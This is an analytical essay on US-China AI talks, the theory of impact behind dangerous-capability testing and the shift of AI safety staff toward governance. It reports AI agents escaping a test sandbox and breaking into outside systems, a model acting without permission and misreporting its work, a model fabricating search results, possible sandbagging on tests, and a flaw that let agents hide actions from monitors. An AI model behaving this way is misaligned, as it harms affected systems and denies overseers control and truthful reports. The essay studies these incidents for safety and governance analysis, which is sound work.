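The US and Chinese governments held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026 as part of a round of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During President Xi's state visit later that week, they agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The White House called it a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, while the Chinese State Council called it an AI dialogue, according to the statements quoted in ChinaTechNews'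 *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Trump prefers "super intelligence" as a general term for AI, so the difference is mostly one of taste, but it could matter later if either side claimed that the channel covered only the most powerful systems.

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, gave the fullest account of the talks' purpose. He said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and that he wanted to prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Governance and safety researchers have a great deal to offer on this subject. A week later, the public statements still did not explain who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China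 AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could stifle AI, while Xi asked for coordination to keep the technology under human control. The Chinese account describes no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The next day Bessent announced what he considered an important result, that humans should always be involved in military decisions. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the Chinese foreign ministry mentioned human control but no limits on military systems. Biden and Xi had already agreed in November 2024 that humans must decide on the use of nuclear weapons. Bessent's version covers more operations, but neither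 government has explained how it would work or be verified.

The Taiwanese news site UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that a second round of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November. In early December, *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* in the Free Press Journal described the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel as unclear.

There is little evidence that governance researchers can take credit for this. Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng, who led the September talks, are responsible for economic policy, and the talks took place within a trade negotiation. Trade is also a good rival explanation. Washington had just tightened its controls on chip exports, and The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* describes Xi's warmth in Shenzhen as an attempt to stop further measures. On that reading, the AI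 dialogue is one of several friendly gestures that either side could drop if the trade dispute got worse. The summer's incidents probably mattered too, since governments are more likely to want a channel for warning about AI incidents when one has happened recently.

Dafoe's theory requires that prepared people be available once the talks turn to details, whether or not researchers started the talks. The talks have hardly reached that stage. At a forum in Hong Kong, senior Chinese experts rejected the calls by the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI to slow AI development, but saw room for cooperation on safety. Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, suggested that the two countries align their definitions of an AI accident and decide which incidents they must report. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University warned that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits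 set for it, so a duty to report only what a company foresaw would miss the worst cases. Gong's suggestion needs a written answer, which a small team could draft before the next meeting.

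## How is such an analysis carried out, and what does it show about safety testing?

The governance theories of 2018–2021 were hard to check partly because hardly anyone had written down beforehand what would count as failure. A good analysis states this at the start. Writers on theories of change differ over details, but the advice of Weiss, Charity Entrepreneurship and the UK government can be summarized in roughly six steps.

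1. Name the outcome, the person or body whose decision matters, and the decision. "Make AI safer" names only a vague outcome. "Persuade a developer's management to hold back a model that could run cyberattacks on its own" names a decision that outsiders can later look for.
2. Write down every link between the work and the outcome, with someone acting in each. This includes the links after the decision, since one company may hold a model back while another releases something similar.
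3. Give each link its evidence and a probability, assuming that the earlier links hold. The evidence might be a precedent, a small trial or only a hunch, and the analyst should say which.
4. Add the other routes by which the work could help, the ways it could do harm, and what would probably happen without it.
5. For each link, state in advance what would show that it had broken. "Developers ignore the test" is too loose, because a developer could read the results, thank the testers and change nothing. "By the end of 2027, no developer has delayed a release because of the test" is better.
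6. Set a date for comparing the chain with events, and choose someone to do it, preferably someone whose job doesn't depend on the answer.

### What the testers expected

In a dangerous-capability test, testers try to get an AI model to do something harmful under controlled conditions, such as break into a computer or help make a biological weapon. Testers stated their theory of impact early, and by 2026 their tests were informing decisions about training and release, so analysts can now check the theory against what happened.

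In *Safety evaluations and standards for AI* (2023), Beth Barnes, who led ARC Evals at the time, a testing group that later became the non-profit METR, worked backward from a catastrophe. If an AI system that threatens human survival ever exists, she reasoned, somebody will have decided to build or release it, probably without meaning any harm. They may have wrongly thought it was safe, or known the risk but expected a rival to do something dangerous anyway. A good test would prevent the mistake about safety. If the test was also specific enough for developers to agree in advance what to do when a model reached a threshold, each could expect the others to hold back, and the pressure to race would ease. Barnes hoped this would give researchers "something like a year" to study models once they were very capable.

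Barnes's group began by testing whether a model could copy itself to new servers, acquire money and other resources, and avoid shutdown. The testers gave the model tools for running code and browsing the internet, then set it tasks. In one, a copy of OpenAI's text-davinci-003 handed part of the job to a second copy, which searched a file, found nothing, reported matches anyway and made up a summary of them. The model also tended to delete the files on its own server. Barnes said the models weren't refusing to do dangerous things, and that their incompetence was the only reason to feel safe.

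The talk covers several of the six steps. Barnes worried that her group's work might show criminals or start-ups what models could do, so the group kept its techniques private by default and planned to have a board of less invested people check its reasoning. She thought developers might sign up because many did not expect to see the warning signs soon. She expected to learn "in the next year or so" whether the work was making progress. But she gave no probabilities, and she admitted she wasn't sure exactly how the work would have an effect. On its website, ARC Evals said it might one day certify companies that followed its proposed voluntary standards.

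Apollo Research, another testing organisation, published its own theory that November. *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023) lists assumptions without which auditing might not be worth the talent and time. One is that regulations require action after a worrying result, since auditors could only make recommendations, which developers were free to ignore. Another is that a model cannot escape while its developer is still training it.

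Together the two statements imply a chain of five links. Neither organisation said exactly what would show that a link had broken, so the signs in the table were chosen with hindsight.

| Link | Who acts | Sign that it has broken |
|---|---|---|
| Detection: a test reveals the capability in time | Testers | A model does damage before anyone knows that it can |
| Belief: other people accept the result | Managers, then rivals and officials | Testers can't say whether the model has crossed the threshold |
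| Commitment: the developer has already promised a response | The developer's management | The developer changes the promise as the threshold gets close |
| Action: the developer responds | The developer's management | Training or release continues as if nothing had happened |
| Rivals: nobody undoes the effect | Other developers and governments | A rival releases a similar model without the precautions |

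### Detection

OpenAI's tests of its Astra model worked about as the theory intended. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might reach the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold in the Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. After further evaluations, *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that it did. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. It was the first model OpenAI had placed at this level, and the company knew it had reached that level before releasing it.

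The July attack on Hugging Face is the counterexample, because the damage came from a test, before any release. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the agents escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into outside systems while trying to complete their assignment. Barnes's group had simulated the dangerous parts of its tasks, with a person making up the reply of someone the model had tried to scam. The harms she discussed came mostly from other people learning from the work, and she did not mention an escape during a test. Apollo Research's assumption about a safe environment came closer to addressing this risk, though it concerned training.

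In biology, Anthropic (2026) reported that its models now passed most of the tests it could run quickly and easily, so it could no longer make a strong case that a given model's risk was low. Passing these tests doesn't show that the risk is high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time it ended.

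A model that recognises a test may also perform badly on purpose. Barnes told 80,000 Hours that she didn't think this very likely, but that a test would then give the same result for a weak model and for a dangerous one clever enough to hide its abilities. In 2023 she had proposed training the model to do well on the task, since a model would have to be extremely capable to resist that. This helps in measuring what a model can do, but is less useful for testing what it chooses to do. Tests of the second kind have become more important now that the strongest models have the abilities in question.

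### Belief

A safety test result has to convince the developer's own managers first, and then people outside the company. The first step succeeded at OpenAI, where managers believed the Astra result, and at Anthropic, where managers applied stricter safeguards even when they were unsure that a model had crossed a threshold.

The theory of impact for safety testing mostly failed outside the AI companies themselves. When Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, it hoped that a model reaching a threshold would help it persuade other companies and governments to act. In 2026 it wrote that this "did not play out in practice", although there had been some effect. Thresholds that looked clear in advance turned out to have a wide "zone of ambiguity" around them, and a company that doubts its own result cannot make a strong case to anyone else. A company can adopt its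 own safeguards as a precaution, but rivals will want better evidence before they give up money or time.

This may not be true of every danger. If a model finds a new security flaw, other engineers can check it within days, whereas checking whether a model helps a novice make a weapon takes a long trial with human participants. I therefore expect outsiders to accept cyber results more readily.

### Commitment

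Anthropic's policy promised stricter safeguards if a model passed a certain level of capability. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company would pause development and deployment if it could not introduce them in time. For more than two years, the evidence for this link was good. Anthropic developed better filters for content about chemical and biological weapons to meet its own standard, and applied that standard from May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first policy, and some governments later required developers to publish such frameworks.

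On 24 February 2026, version 3.0 of the policy dropped the pledge to pause and separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it recommended for the whole industry. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic also cited the ambiguous tests, a political climate hostile to regulation, and safeguards that one company might be unable to provide. It pointed to a RAND report that describes the highest level of security for a model's files as "currently not possible". The company said it could have kept the old structure by defining the higher safeguards loosely enough to meet easily, but that this would have defeated the purpose.

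GovAI stresses that Anthropic did not lower any of its existing safeguards. The company also promised regular public reports on risk, with outside review in some circumstances, and a published list of nonbinding safety goals on which it would grade itself. But according to thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow the subject closely thought that Anthropic had broken its commitments, and some concluded that no developer's safety promises were worth much.

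In the theory of impact, the promise matters because it binds the developer when keeping it requires a sacrifice. Anthropic made the pledge when the higher levels were far away and largely undefined, and removed it when they were closer and it could see what it would have to give up. Barnes expects developers to sign because they don't expect to reach the threshold soon. A company that signs for that reason hasn't yet decided to make the sacrifice, so its promise is fragile, and the windfall clause has the same weakness.

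Companies can also make their rules stricter. OpenAI began rewriting its Preparedness Framework as Astra approached the Critical threshold, and *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20 per cent of computing power. Still, a rule that a company can rewrite at any time is a weak link, whether the changes tighten or loosen it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) went through four more versions between April and July.

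### Action

Developers made some sacrifices to respond to danger in 2026, but most of their responses did not follow the route the testers had described.

| Date in 2026 | What the developer did | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources to safety | The Hugging Face attack, along with early evidence about Astra |
| September | OpenAI released Astra with stronger safeguards | A capability test |
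| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI paused training of its most capable models | An agent in training got limited internet access |
| Late September | OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Tests of the model's behaviour |
| 30 November | Anthropic announced a delay of at least six weeks in training its next model | No specific incident, according to the company |

Only the release of Astra fits the whole chain up to this link. A test found the capability, OpenAI believed the result, and an existing framework required stronger safeguards. OpenAI limited the full cyber abilities to a small group of testers, according to Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The test therefore affected who could use the abilities more than whether the model was released.

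Incidents were the main cause of the pauses. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, linked the August pause to an unreleased model's escape from its sandbox, the closed environment in which a developer runs a model. In September, an agent that was supposed to work offline found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then halted training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models.

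Monitoring therefore did some of what testing was supposed to do under the theory, but it has gaps too. In October METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, described a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not checked this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

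#### The model that OpenAI held back

GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a test stopping a release. It had become better at complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits users set. It sometimes carried on without asking permission, used outside tools when that could be unsafe, and misreported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

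These tests measured how the model behaves, while the 2023 theory was about what a model is able to do. Barnes had said then that alignment would become part of the safety argument once models were capable enough to be dangerous, and by 2026 it had. A capability test can detect dangerous abilities, but once a company has decided to sell a model that has them, it needs other evidence that the model will not misuse them.

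OpenAI's decision to shelve the model is weaker evidence than it looks that developers would hold back dangerous models. Customers don't want an assistant that exceeds its instructions and gives false reports of its work, so a developer with no interest in catastrophic risk might have held this one back too. A harder case would be a model that customers like but that endangers other people. OpenAI also plans to keep refining the model, so the decision delays the product without abandoning it.

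The earlier Astra came closer to that harder case. Before its release, the UK's AI Security Institute ran it through simulated cyber tasks without OpenAI's standard safeguards. Astra completed an unauthorised attack on software that other programs depend on in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for an earlier model. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports the institute's caution that the model may have behaved differently because it realised it was in a simulation. OpenAI still released Astra, relying on safeguards that the institute's test had left out. That may have been reasonable, but it makes those safeguards the most important thing to test.

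### Rivals

The time a developer can gain by waiting depends on how far behind its competitors are. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in November that American developers are usually at most a few months apart and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve months, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

Suppose the leading company is three months ahead of a rival that keeps to its own schedule. If the leader waits six weeks, the new capability arrives six weeks late. If it waits a year, the capability arrives only three months late, because the rival gets there first. So a company acting alone can delay a capability by no more than its lead. Amodei roughly estimates that all the American companies together could delay for six to twelve months before a Chinese developer caught up. The year that Barnes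 hoped for is at the top of that range, and it would require the agreement between developers that her theory described.

The actual delays were much shorter. OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days and Anthropic's delay is set to last at least six weeks, so neither is long enough to show how rivals would respond to a serious one. Short pauses can still be useful. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments, and they found previously unknown flaws that let them reach the live internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company fixed the flaws before resuming training on 1 October.

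No agreement yet protects a company that pauses. OpenAI says its pause hurt its competitive position and that it decided to pause without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. Its leaders now propose shared limits on capability, which a company could exceed only after showing that it had adequate safeguards. Amodei wants a law that blocks the training or deployment of models above certain thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that the danger of losing control depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back. In 2023, Apollo Research had assumed that regulations would require them to do so.

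Shared limits would again depend on whether companies believe one another. OpenAI suggests basing the limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, together with other evaluations. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories' figures are hard to compare and that perplexity does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's published figures, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). A company that suspected its rivals of understating their progress would have little reason to wait for them.

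### Other routes, harms and the review date

Testing can help even if rivals never agree to anything. Apollo Research argued that good tests let developers work on alignment by trial and error, instead of having to get it right at the first attempt. The withdrawal of GPT-6.1 Astra fits this argument well, since OpenAI is now investigating why its newer model got worse. Anthropic's experience supports another route, in which a threshold makes a growing company require safeguards before launch. Both routes work within a single developer, so they avoid the two links with the worst record.

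Safety testing could lead to escapes, false confidence and training to the test. Apollo Research warned that keeping only the models that pass could also favour those best at deceiving testers. It pointed out that auditors with only a few large customers have a reason to please them, as financial auditors did before the 2008 crisis. Nobody has shown how often these harms occur in AI testing.

The pauses are the easiest case in which to judge what would have happened without the tests. A company whose agents had just broken into another company's systems would probably have stopped to repair its defences even if no one had ever written a theory about capability thresholds. Testers can claim more credit for the restrictions on Astra, because the model had to be tested before anyone knew that it needed them.

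A reviewer following Barnes's rough review date would have looked in early 2024. They would have found Anthropic's policy in force and other large developers adopting similar ones, and might have concluded that the theory was working. Two years later, the commitment no longer held. Reviewers should therefore return to a theory about thresholds whenever a model gets close to a threshold, as well as on a set date. The next occasion comes in January 2027, when Anthropic will decide whether its safety work has progressed enough to start the delayed training. Amodei has said that the delay will continue if it hasn't. Outsiders could check that decision properly only if Anthropic said beforehand how much progress would be enough.

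## Did this scrutiny shift effort from technical work to governance?

Safety tests have held up better than the promises and agreements meant to follow from them. Someone might conclude from this that the field needs fewer people designing tests and more working on laws.

Theory-of-impact analysis can lead a technical researcher to governance work. A technical result reduces risk only if somebody uses it, so anyone who traces its effects eventually reaches a decision by a developer or a government. The hypothetical team with the safety test controlled the first of its five links and part of the second. If the remaining links look weak, the obvious next step is to strengthen them, and much of that work is governance. The same reasoning can also support technical work, because a law that requires a safety test achieves little if nobody can design a good one. The analysis therefore gives a reason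 to work on whichever link looks weakest, and people disagree about which one that is.

### Critch's case for a social model

In *Safety isn't safety without a social model*, Critch (2024) argued that no field of AI research is certain to help, including technical alignment and technical safety. He was addressing researchers who want such a field so that they can stop worrying about corporate ethics and geopolitics. For example, an AI system that faithfully obeys its user will also help a user who is building an unsafe AI system.

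Critch also rejected the usual division between safety research, which makes humanity safer, and capabilities research, which brings powerful AI closer. He repeated his 2020 argument that advances in alignment speed up the release of powerful systems, but he did not think this was always bad. If powerful AI arrives late, there might be a large stock of spare computing power that it could use to grow abruptly, so an earlier arrival could be safer.

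Critch did not tell researchers to move into governance. He asked readers not to take the essay as an argument for or against any area, and he wanted technical staff to think through who would receive their ideas and what those people would do with them. This is close to asking for a theory of impact, which a researcher could work out without changing jobs.

One commenter on *Safety isn't safety without a social model* replied that work on obedience can still be worth doing without a detailed social model. Whether it is worth doing depends on whether disobedient systems or badly intentioned users are the larger danger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that disobedient systems pose a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe and badly intentioned users a 5 per cent risk. If work on obedience cuts the first risk by a quarter and raises the second by a fifth, it removes five percentage points of risk and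 adds one. If the two risks are swapped, it removes 1.25 points and adds four. The commenter's point is fair, but choosing between the two sets of numbers requires some view of who will use the technology.

In a talk, *Sociotechnical AI safety*, Critch's co-author David Krueger described a "ditch of danger". Companies have little reason to release a badly aligned system, because it isn't useful. As alignment improves, the system becomes useful enough to sell before it becomes trustworthy. On this account, some technical progress could make things worse unless an institution can stop the release. Stephen Casper, a critic of interpretability, took a similar view in *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge* (2025). He traced the field's focus on technical alignment to its long-standing worry about rogue systems, and pointed out that harm can also come from people's deliberate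 choices or from complex effects across society.

### Who changed course?

The best-documented career change is that of Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who critiqued the theories on Nanda's list. He had worked on interpretability and on training models from human feedback, and had taught on technical courses in London and Berkeley. Early in his critique, he describes giving a talk on AI risks, followed by a presentation on interpretability, after which an audience member said, "I don't understand, what's the point of doing this?"

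Segerie argued for leaving interpretability because a project with many aims usually serves each of them worse than a project designed for that aim alone. Defenders of interpretability said it would help rivals coordinate, among many other benefits. He answered that anyone who wants more coordination should "just work on coordination". He also argued that enough coordination would ensure humanity's survival but no amount of interpretability would, since even a complete understanding of AI models would not stop a reckless company from releasing a dangerous one.

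The rule assumes that coordination doesn't depend on technical work. But developers who now propose shared limits on capability cannot check one another's figures, and a better way to check them might help an agreement more than another meeting would. Segerie's own choices since then partly reflect this.

In March 2024, seven months after the critique, he and his colleagues created the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA) in Paris. In its announcement, CeSIA said that AI safety is fundamentally a coordination problem, and that poor understanding among the public and policymakers would hold up any technical solution. By then it had eight employees, who were contributing to the EU's code of practice, holding round tables with regulators and companies, teaching university courses, and advising YouTubers, one of whose videos reached three million views.

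The centre also kept a technical research arm. One of its projects, a benchmark called BELLS, tests the safeguards that monitor a language model for misuse. Every safeguard detected less than 34.2 per cent of at least one set of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's rules. CeSIA lists a "new narrative" beside most of its technical projects, meaning a point its staff can make when they talk to people about AI risk. For BELLS, it is that safeguards are not ready yet. Segerie's *CV* (2026) includes several papers on evaluating AI systems since the move. He still does technical research, but he now expects it to help mainly by persuading officials and the public.

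The question from the audience probably contributed to the change, since Segerie built his critique around it. But he had already been running AI safety courses, so outreach was not new to him. He later wrote that he was "very confident" that the new work reduced risk much more than the old, though he was head of the organisation concerned.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, for two decades the best-known home of theoretical alignment research, made a larger change in 2024. It turned to communications and policy because its leaders had concluded that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. This is a kind of theory-of-impact reasoning, but it concerns the first step, whether researchers would find a solution at all, rather than who would adopt it.

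*The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (Segerie, 2026) quotes Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, as saying that he once expected the risk of misaligned AI to require deep new insights. He now thinks researchers know of about 40 measures, none of them especially hard, that would remove much of the problem, but he has become far more pessimistic about how many of them companies will adopt. Redwood still does technical research, which suggests that a researcher can see adoption as the main obstacle and respond by designing measures that companies are more likely to adopt.

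### Who stayed in technical work?

Others took the question seriously but didn't change direction. Abram Demski, an alignment researcher who was considering more interpretability work, read Segerie's critique to give it "a chance to talk me out of it" and reported that it mostly hadn't. He thought many of the objections came down to existing work being unimpressive, which he took as a reason to do better work. His own theory of impact was to find the part of a model that represents what it is searching for and redirect it, and he thought Segerie had barely criticised that idea. Still, he recommended the critique to people choosing between interpretability and other areas.

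Rohin Shah also stayed, but changed which projects he chose. He had become less keen on tracing by hand how a model performs a small artificial task, and more keen on using interpretability for practical jobs such as fixing a fault in a model. Practical jobs test a researcher's understanding, because someone who has misunderstood the model will fail at them. Google DeepMind's interpretability team later made much the same change. In these cases, scrutiny moved effort from one kind of technical work to another.

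### What did the experts prefer?

*Big Picture AI Safety* gives some idea of what experienced people choose when asked for a theory of change. Between March 2023 and February 2024, an interviewer for FAR AI, a safety research organisation, asked 17 experts which direction would reduce existential risk most, and how. Mechanistic interpretability was the most popular choice, with six in favour and two against. Four favoured tests of a model's outward behaviour, and four favoured governance research or technical research that would help governments.

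If asking people for a theory of change reliably led them to governance, more of the interviewees should have chosen it. But the interviews are weak evidence, because the interviewer changed the questions as the project went on and did not raise every topic with everyone. He also chose people partly for the diversity of their opinions, and nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was available.

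Answers to another question make the line between technical work and governance look less clear. When asked how the field might have prevented a catastrophe, eight people mentioned technical solutions and seven mentioned regulation. Five of the eight meant thorough safety tests, which developers could run voluntarily or governments could require. Several governance ideas were also technical, such as working out how an international watchdog could detect that someone was training a large model.

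Three interviewees thought the field had long underestimated public outreach and policy. Jamie Bernardi attributed this to mistrust of governments and doubt that societies can solve coordination problems. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, suspected that people wanted the solution to be technical because they enjoyed technical work. Bernardi's explanation is consistent with careful theory-of-impact analysis. A researcher who thinks government action very unlikely could conclude that the best hope is a technique so good and cheap that developers adopt it anyway, and so remain in technical work.

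A few interviewees objected to the project itself because they thought people in AI safety already spent too much time on theories of impact.

Preferences may have changed since. According to Segerie's 2026 post, AI safety leaders surveyed at a summit that February ranked advocacy, policy and governance as their top priorities. But they answered a different question from FAR AI's interviewees, so the two results don't establish a trend.

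### What do the staff numbers show?

Estimates of full-time staff at AI safety organisations show a clear change in the balance between technical and non-technical work (governance, policy, advocacy and forecasting).

| | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | about 300 | about 600 |
| Non-technical | about 100 | about 500 |
| Non-technical share | 25% | 45% |

Technical staff doubled, adding about 300 people, while non-technical staff grew fivefold, adding about 400. Technical work therefore did not shrink. Most of the change came from new people and new organisations.

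The figures are rough. They rely on websites and guesses about how many of an organisation's staff work on AI safety, and the 2022 and 2025 figures come from different lists. The 2025 list includes 25 non-technical staff at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, but someone at the centre thought that perhaps a quarter of its work bore directly on governing very advanced AI. The list includes ten technical staff at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, but someone there estimated that it had 18. These two corrections would make the shift look smaller. The figures also leave out most university researchers, technical and non-technical, who work on safety without calling it that.

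The 2025 list also gives some idea of where technical people went. About 120 worked at organisations it classes as interpretability, including 57 at six organisations that started in 2024, the year after Segerie's critique. About 100 worked at three organisations that test models: METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute. The list counts these 100 as technical, though the theory of impact for their work depends heavily on regulators and company policies. Counting them as governance would make governance the larger side, with around 600 people against 500. A large part of any shift may therefore have happened within technical work, as people designed research for officials and managers to use.

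### Does governance research have the same problem?

There is much less evidence on funding than on staffing. People who favour broader, less technical projects complain that funders still lean heavily toward technical work because its success is easier to judge. The staff numbers don't support a strong version of this complaint, but salaries and computing costs differ between technical and governance work, so funding could be divided quite differently.

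Some advocates argue that governance has its own version of the problem. *We're Not Advertising Enough* (Mass Driver, 22 May 2025) estimated that the field had at least three governance researchers for every advocate. Mass Driver is the forum name of Jason Green-Lowe, who led the Center for AI Policy, a small advocacy group in Washington. He counted about 202 full-time researchers and 56 advocates working on American AI governance, a ratio of 3.6 to one. He did not publish the names, and he left out government staff and his own ten employees.

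Green-Lowe asked how many steps separate each activity from a government changing AI developers' incentives. He put government itself at zero steps, political work such as persuading a legislator at one, drafting a law at two, commenting on a particular law at three, and general theorising about AI policy at four. He thought most governance research was too abstract to help an advocate with any particular bill.

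His main argument was that research helps by making advocates more effective, so its value depends on how many advocates there are. If each researcher made every advocate 1 per cent more effective, 56 advocates supported by 202 researchers would do the work of about 169 unaided advocates (56 × 3.02). If half the researchers became advocates, the resulting 157 advocates and 101 researchers would do the work of about 316 (157 × 2.01). Under this formula, the best split never has more researchers than advocates, however much each researcher helps.

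The formula assumes that researchers only make advocates more persuasive, but researchers also help decide what advocates should ask for. Suppose a campaign has a 60 per cent chance of asking for something helpful and a 40 per cent chance of asking for something equally harmful. The expected value of each advocate's work is then 0.6 − 0.4, or 0.2 units. If research raises the chance of a helpful request to 70 per cent, the expected value doubles to 0.4. At 50 per cent, hiring more advocates would achieve nothing on average. Dafoe's view that research is valuable mostly because it trains people whom officials later trust is another reason to think the formula undervalues researchers.

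In his 2026 post, Segerie came to the same conclusion as Green-Lowe. He thought there should be one advocate for each researcher, or even three, because companies were not applying the best practices that researchers already had. He and his colleagues searched 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI for exact words, and found "cyber" in 518 and "takeover" in one. After a commenter pointed out that this missed other wording, he accepted that about 7 per cent raised some form of losing control over AI, though he still put explicit talk of existential risk below 1 per cent. He also cited a count of 97 meetings on AI that senior European Commission officials held in 2023, 84 with industry and 12 with civil society.

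These figures show that few people raise the subject with officials, but not that officials would act if more people did. Segerie cites a study in which a ten-minute doorstep conversation shifted people's attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations, and he concludes that advocates must repeat themselves many times. In his most encouraging example, one campaigner in Canada persuaded a cross-party group of MPs to sign a statement on superintelligence, and parliamentary hearings followed, though hearings are still several steps away from a change in how companies develop AI.

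Advocacy can also do harm. When a LessWrong post in 2022 urged more people to leave technical research and work on buying time, many readers replied that people would do the outreach badly and it would backfire. Funders have a related reason to prefer research, since a failed study wastes money but failed advocacy can make AI policy partisan or leave behind a bad law. Segerie answers that AI policy is already partisan and the rules are already flawed. That is true, but more advocacy could still make them worse. He and Green-Lowe both ran organisations that would benefit if donors took their advice. Segerie said so at the start of his post, and most of the field's institutional donors had turned down Green-Lowe's group.

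### What else could have caused the shift?

The timing suggests that theory-of-impact scrutiny was not the main cause. Asking for theories of impact became more common between about 2018 and 2022, but technical staff numbers began to climb quickly around 2020. Non-technical staff numbers had grown fairly steadily for a decade, and their growth seems to have picked up around 2023, just after ChatGPT's release. Bernardi said in a FAR AI interview that ChatGPT had caused the rush of interest among policymakers.

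Some of the new hiring was also outside the field's control. The EU's AI Office, the UK's AI Security Institute and their US equivalent did not exist in 2022, and they account for about 85 of the non-technical staff in the 2025 list, or more than a fifth of the increase. Governments would probably have staffed these offices even if no safety researcher had written a theory of impact, though they might have hired different people.

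Faster progress in AI also gave some people a reason to move into governance and others a reason to stay in technical work but do it differently. If dangerous systems might arrive within a few years, a research programme that needs fifteen is unlikely to finish in time, but a law passed soon could still matter. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, told an interviewer from FAR AI that theoretical research had been the best available option when models were weak, and that experiments became much more useful once models were capable enough to study.

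Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research first estimated the risk of an AI takeover at about 45 per cent if the world carried on roughly as it was, and about 7 per cent under a strong international agreement with a slowdown. He later raised the second figure to about 19 per cent, so by his estimates the agreement would remove about 58 per cent of the risk rather than 84 per cent. Part of this benefit comes from giving technical researchers time to finish their work and developers time to apply it, so this case for political effort assumes that technical work continues.

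The most likely explanation is that public attention and government money created most of the new governance jobs, and that analyzing impact made some technical people more willing to take them. Segerie's case supports the second part, but it is only one case, and people who considered their impact and stayed in technical work had less reason to write about it. There is somewhat stronger evidence that scrutiny shifted technical research itself toward practical tasks and tests that officials can use, because Shah and Google DeepMind's team explained their changes in those terms.

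The Survival and Flourishing Fund could test this further by calculating what share of applicants in each round proposed governance work. Its forms have required a plan for impact since at least the second half of 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released in November 2022. If the share rose only after that release, the requirement probably did little to cause the increase.

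## Does the method favour levers that are easy to describe?

Examining theories of impact can change which projects people choose within technical work or governance, even if nobody moves between the two. A funder who asks every applicant for a theory of impact will find some much easier to follow than others. It takes one sentence to explain that a limit on chip sales would leave fewer groups able to train a dangerous model, but several pages to explain how a better-informed civil service would make AI safer, and much of that explanation would be guesswork. The objection to the method is that work with a short chain of easily named steps scores well even when work with a vaguer path to impact is worth more.

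The charge holds if reviewers rate legible work, meaning work that an outsider can easily understand and check, too highly compared with everything else, even if that work is good. Several things could cause reviewers to overrate it, and a funder would have to deal with each differently.

### Long chains lose marks for being complete

The hypothetical team with the safety test listed five links, gave each a probability of 0.6, and got an overall probability of about 0.08. Suppose another applicant proposes to persuade a legislator to sponsor a bill that requires safety tests. She lists two links, that the legislator agrees and that the bill passes, and also gives each 0.6. Her overall probability is 0.36, more than four times the team's.

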